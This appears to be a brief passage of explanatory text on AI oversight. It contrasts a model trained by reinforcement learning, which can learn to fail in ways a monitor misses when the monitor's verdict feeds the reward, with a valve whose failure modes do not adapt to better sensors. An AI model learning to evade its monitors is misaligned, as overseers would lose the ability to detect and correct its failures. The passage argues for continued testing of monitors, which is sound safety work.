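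Reinforcement learning can also train a model to fail in ways a monitor misses when the monitor's verdict enters the reward, whereas a valve doesn't change how it fails when a plant installs a better sensor. Engineers therefore have to keep testing an alarm that worked well at the start of a run.
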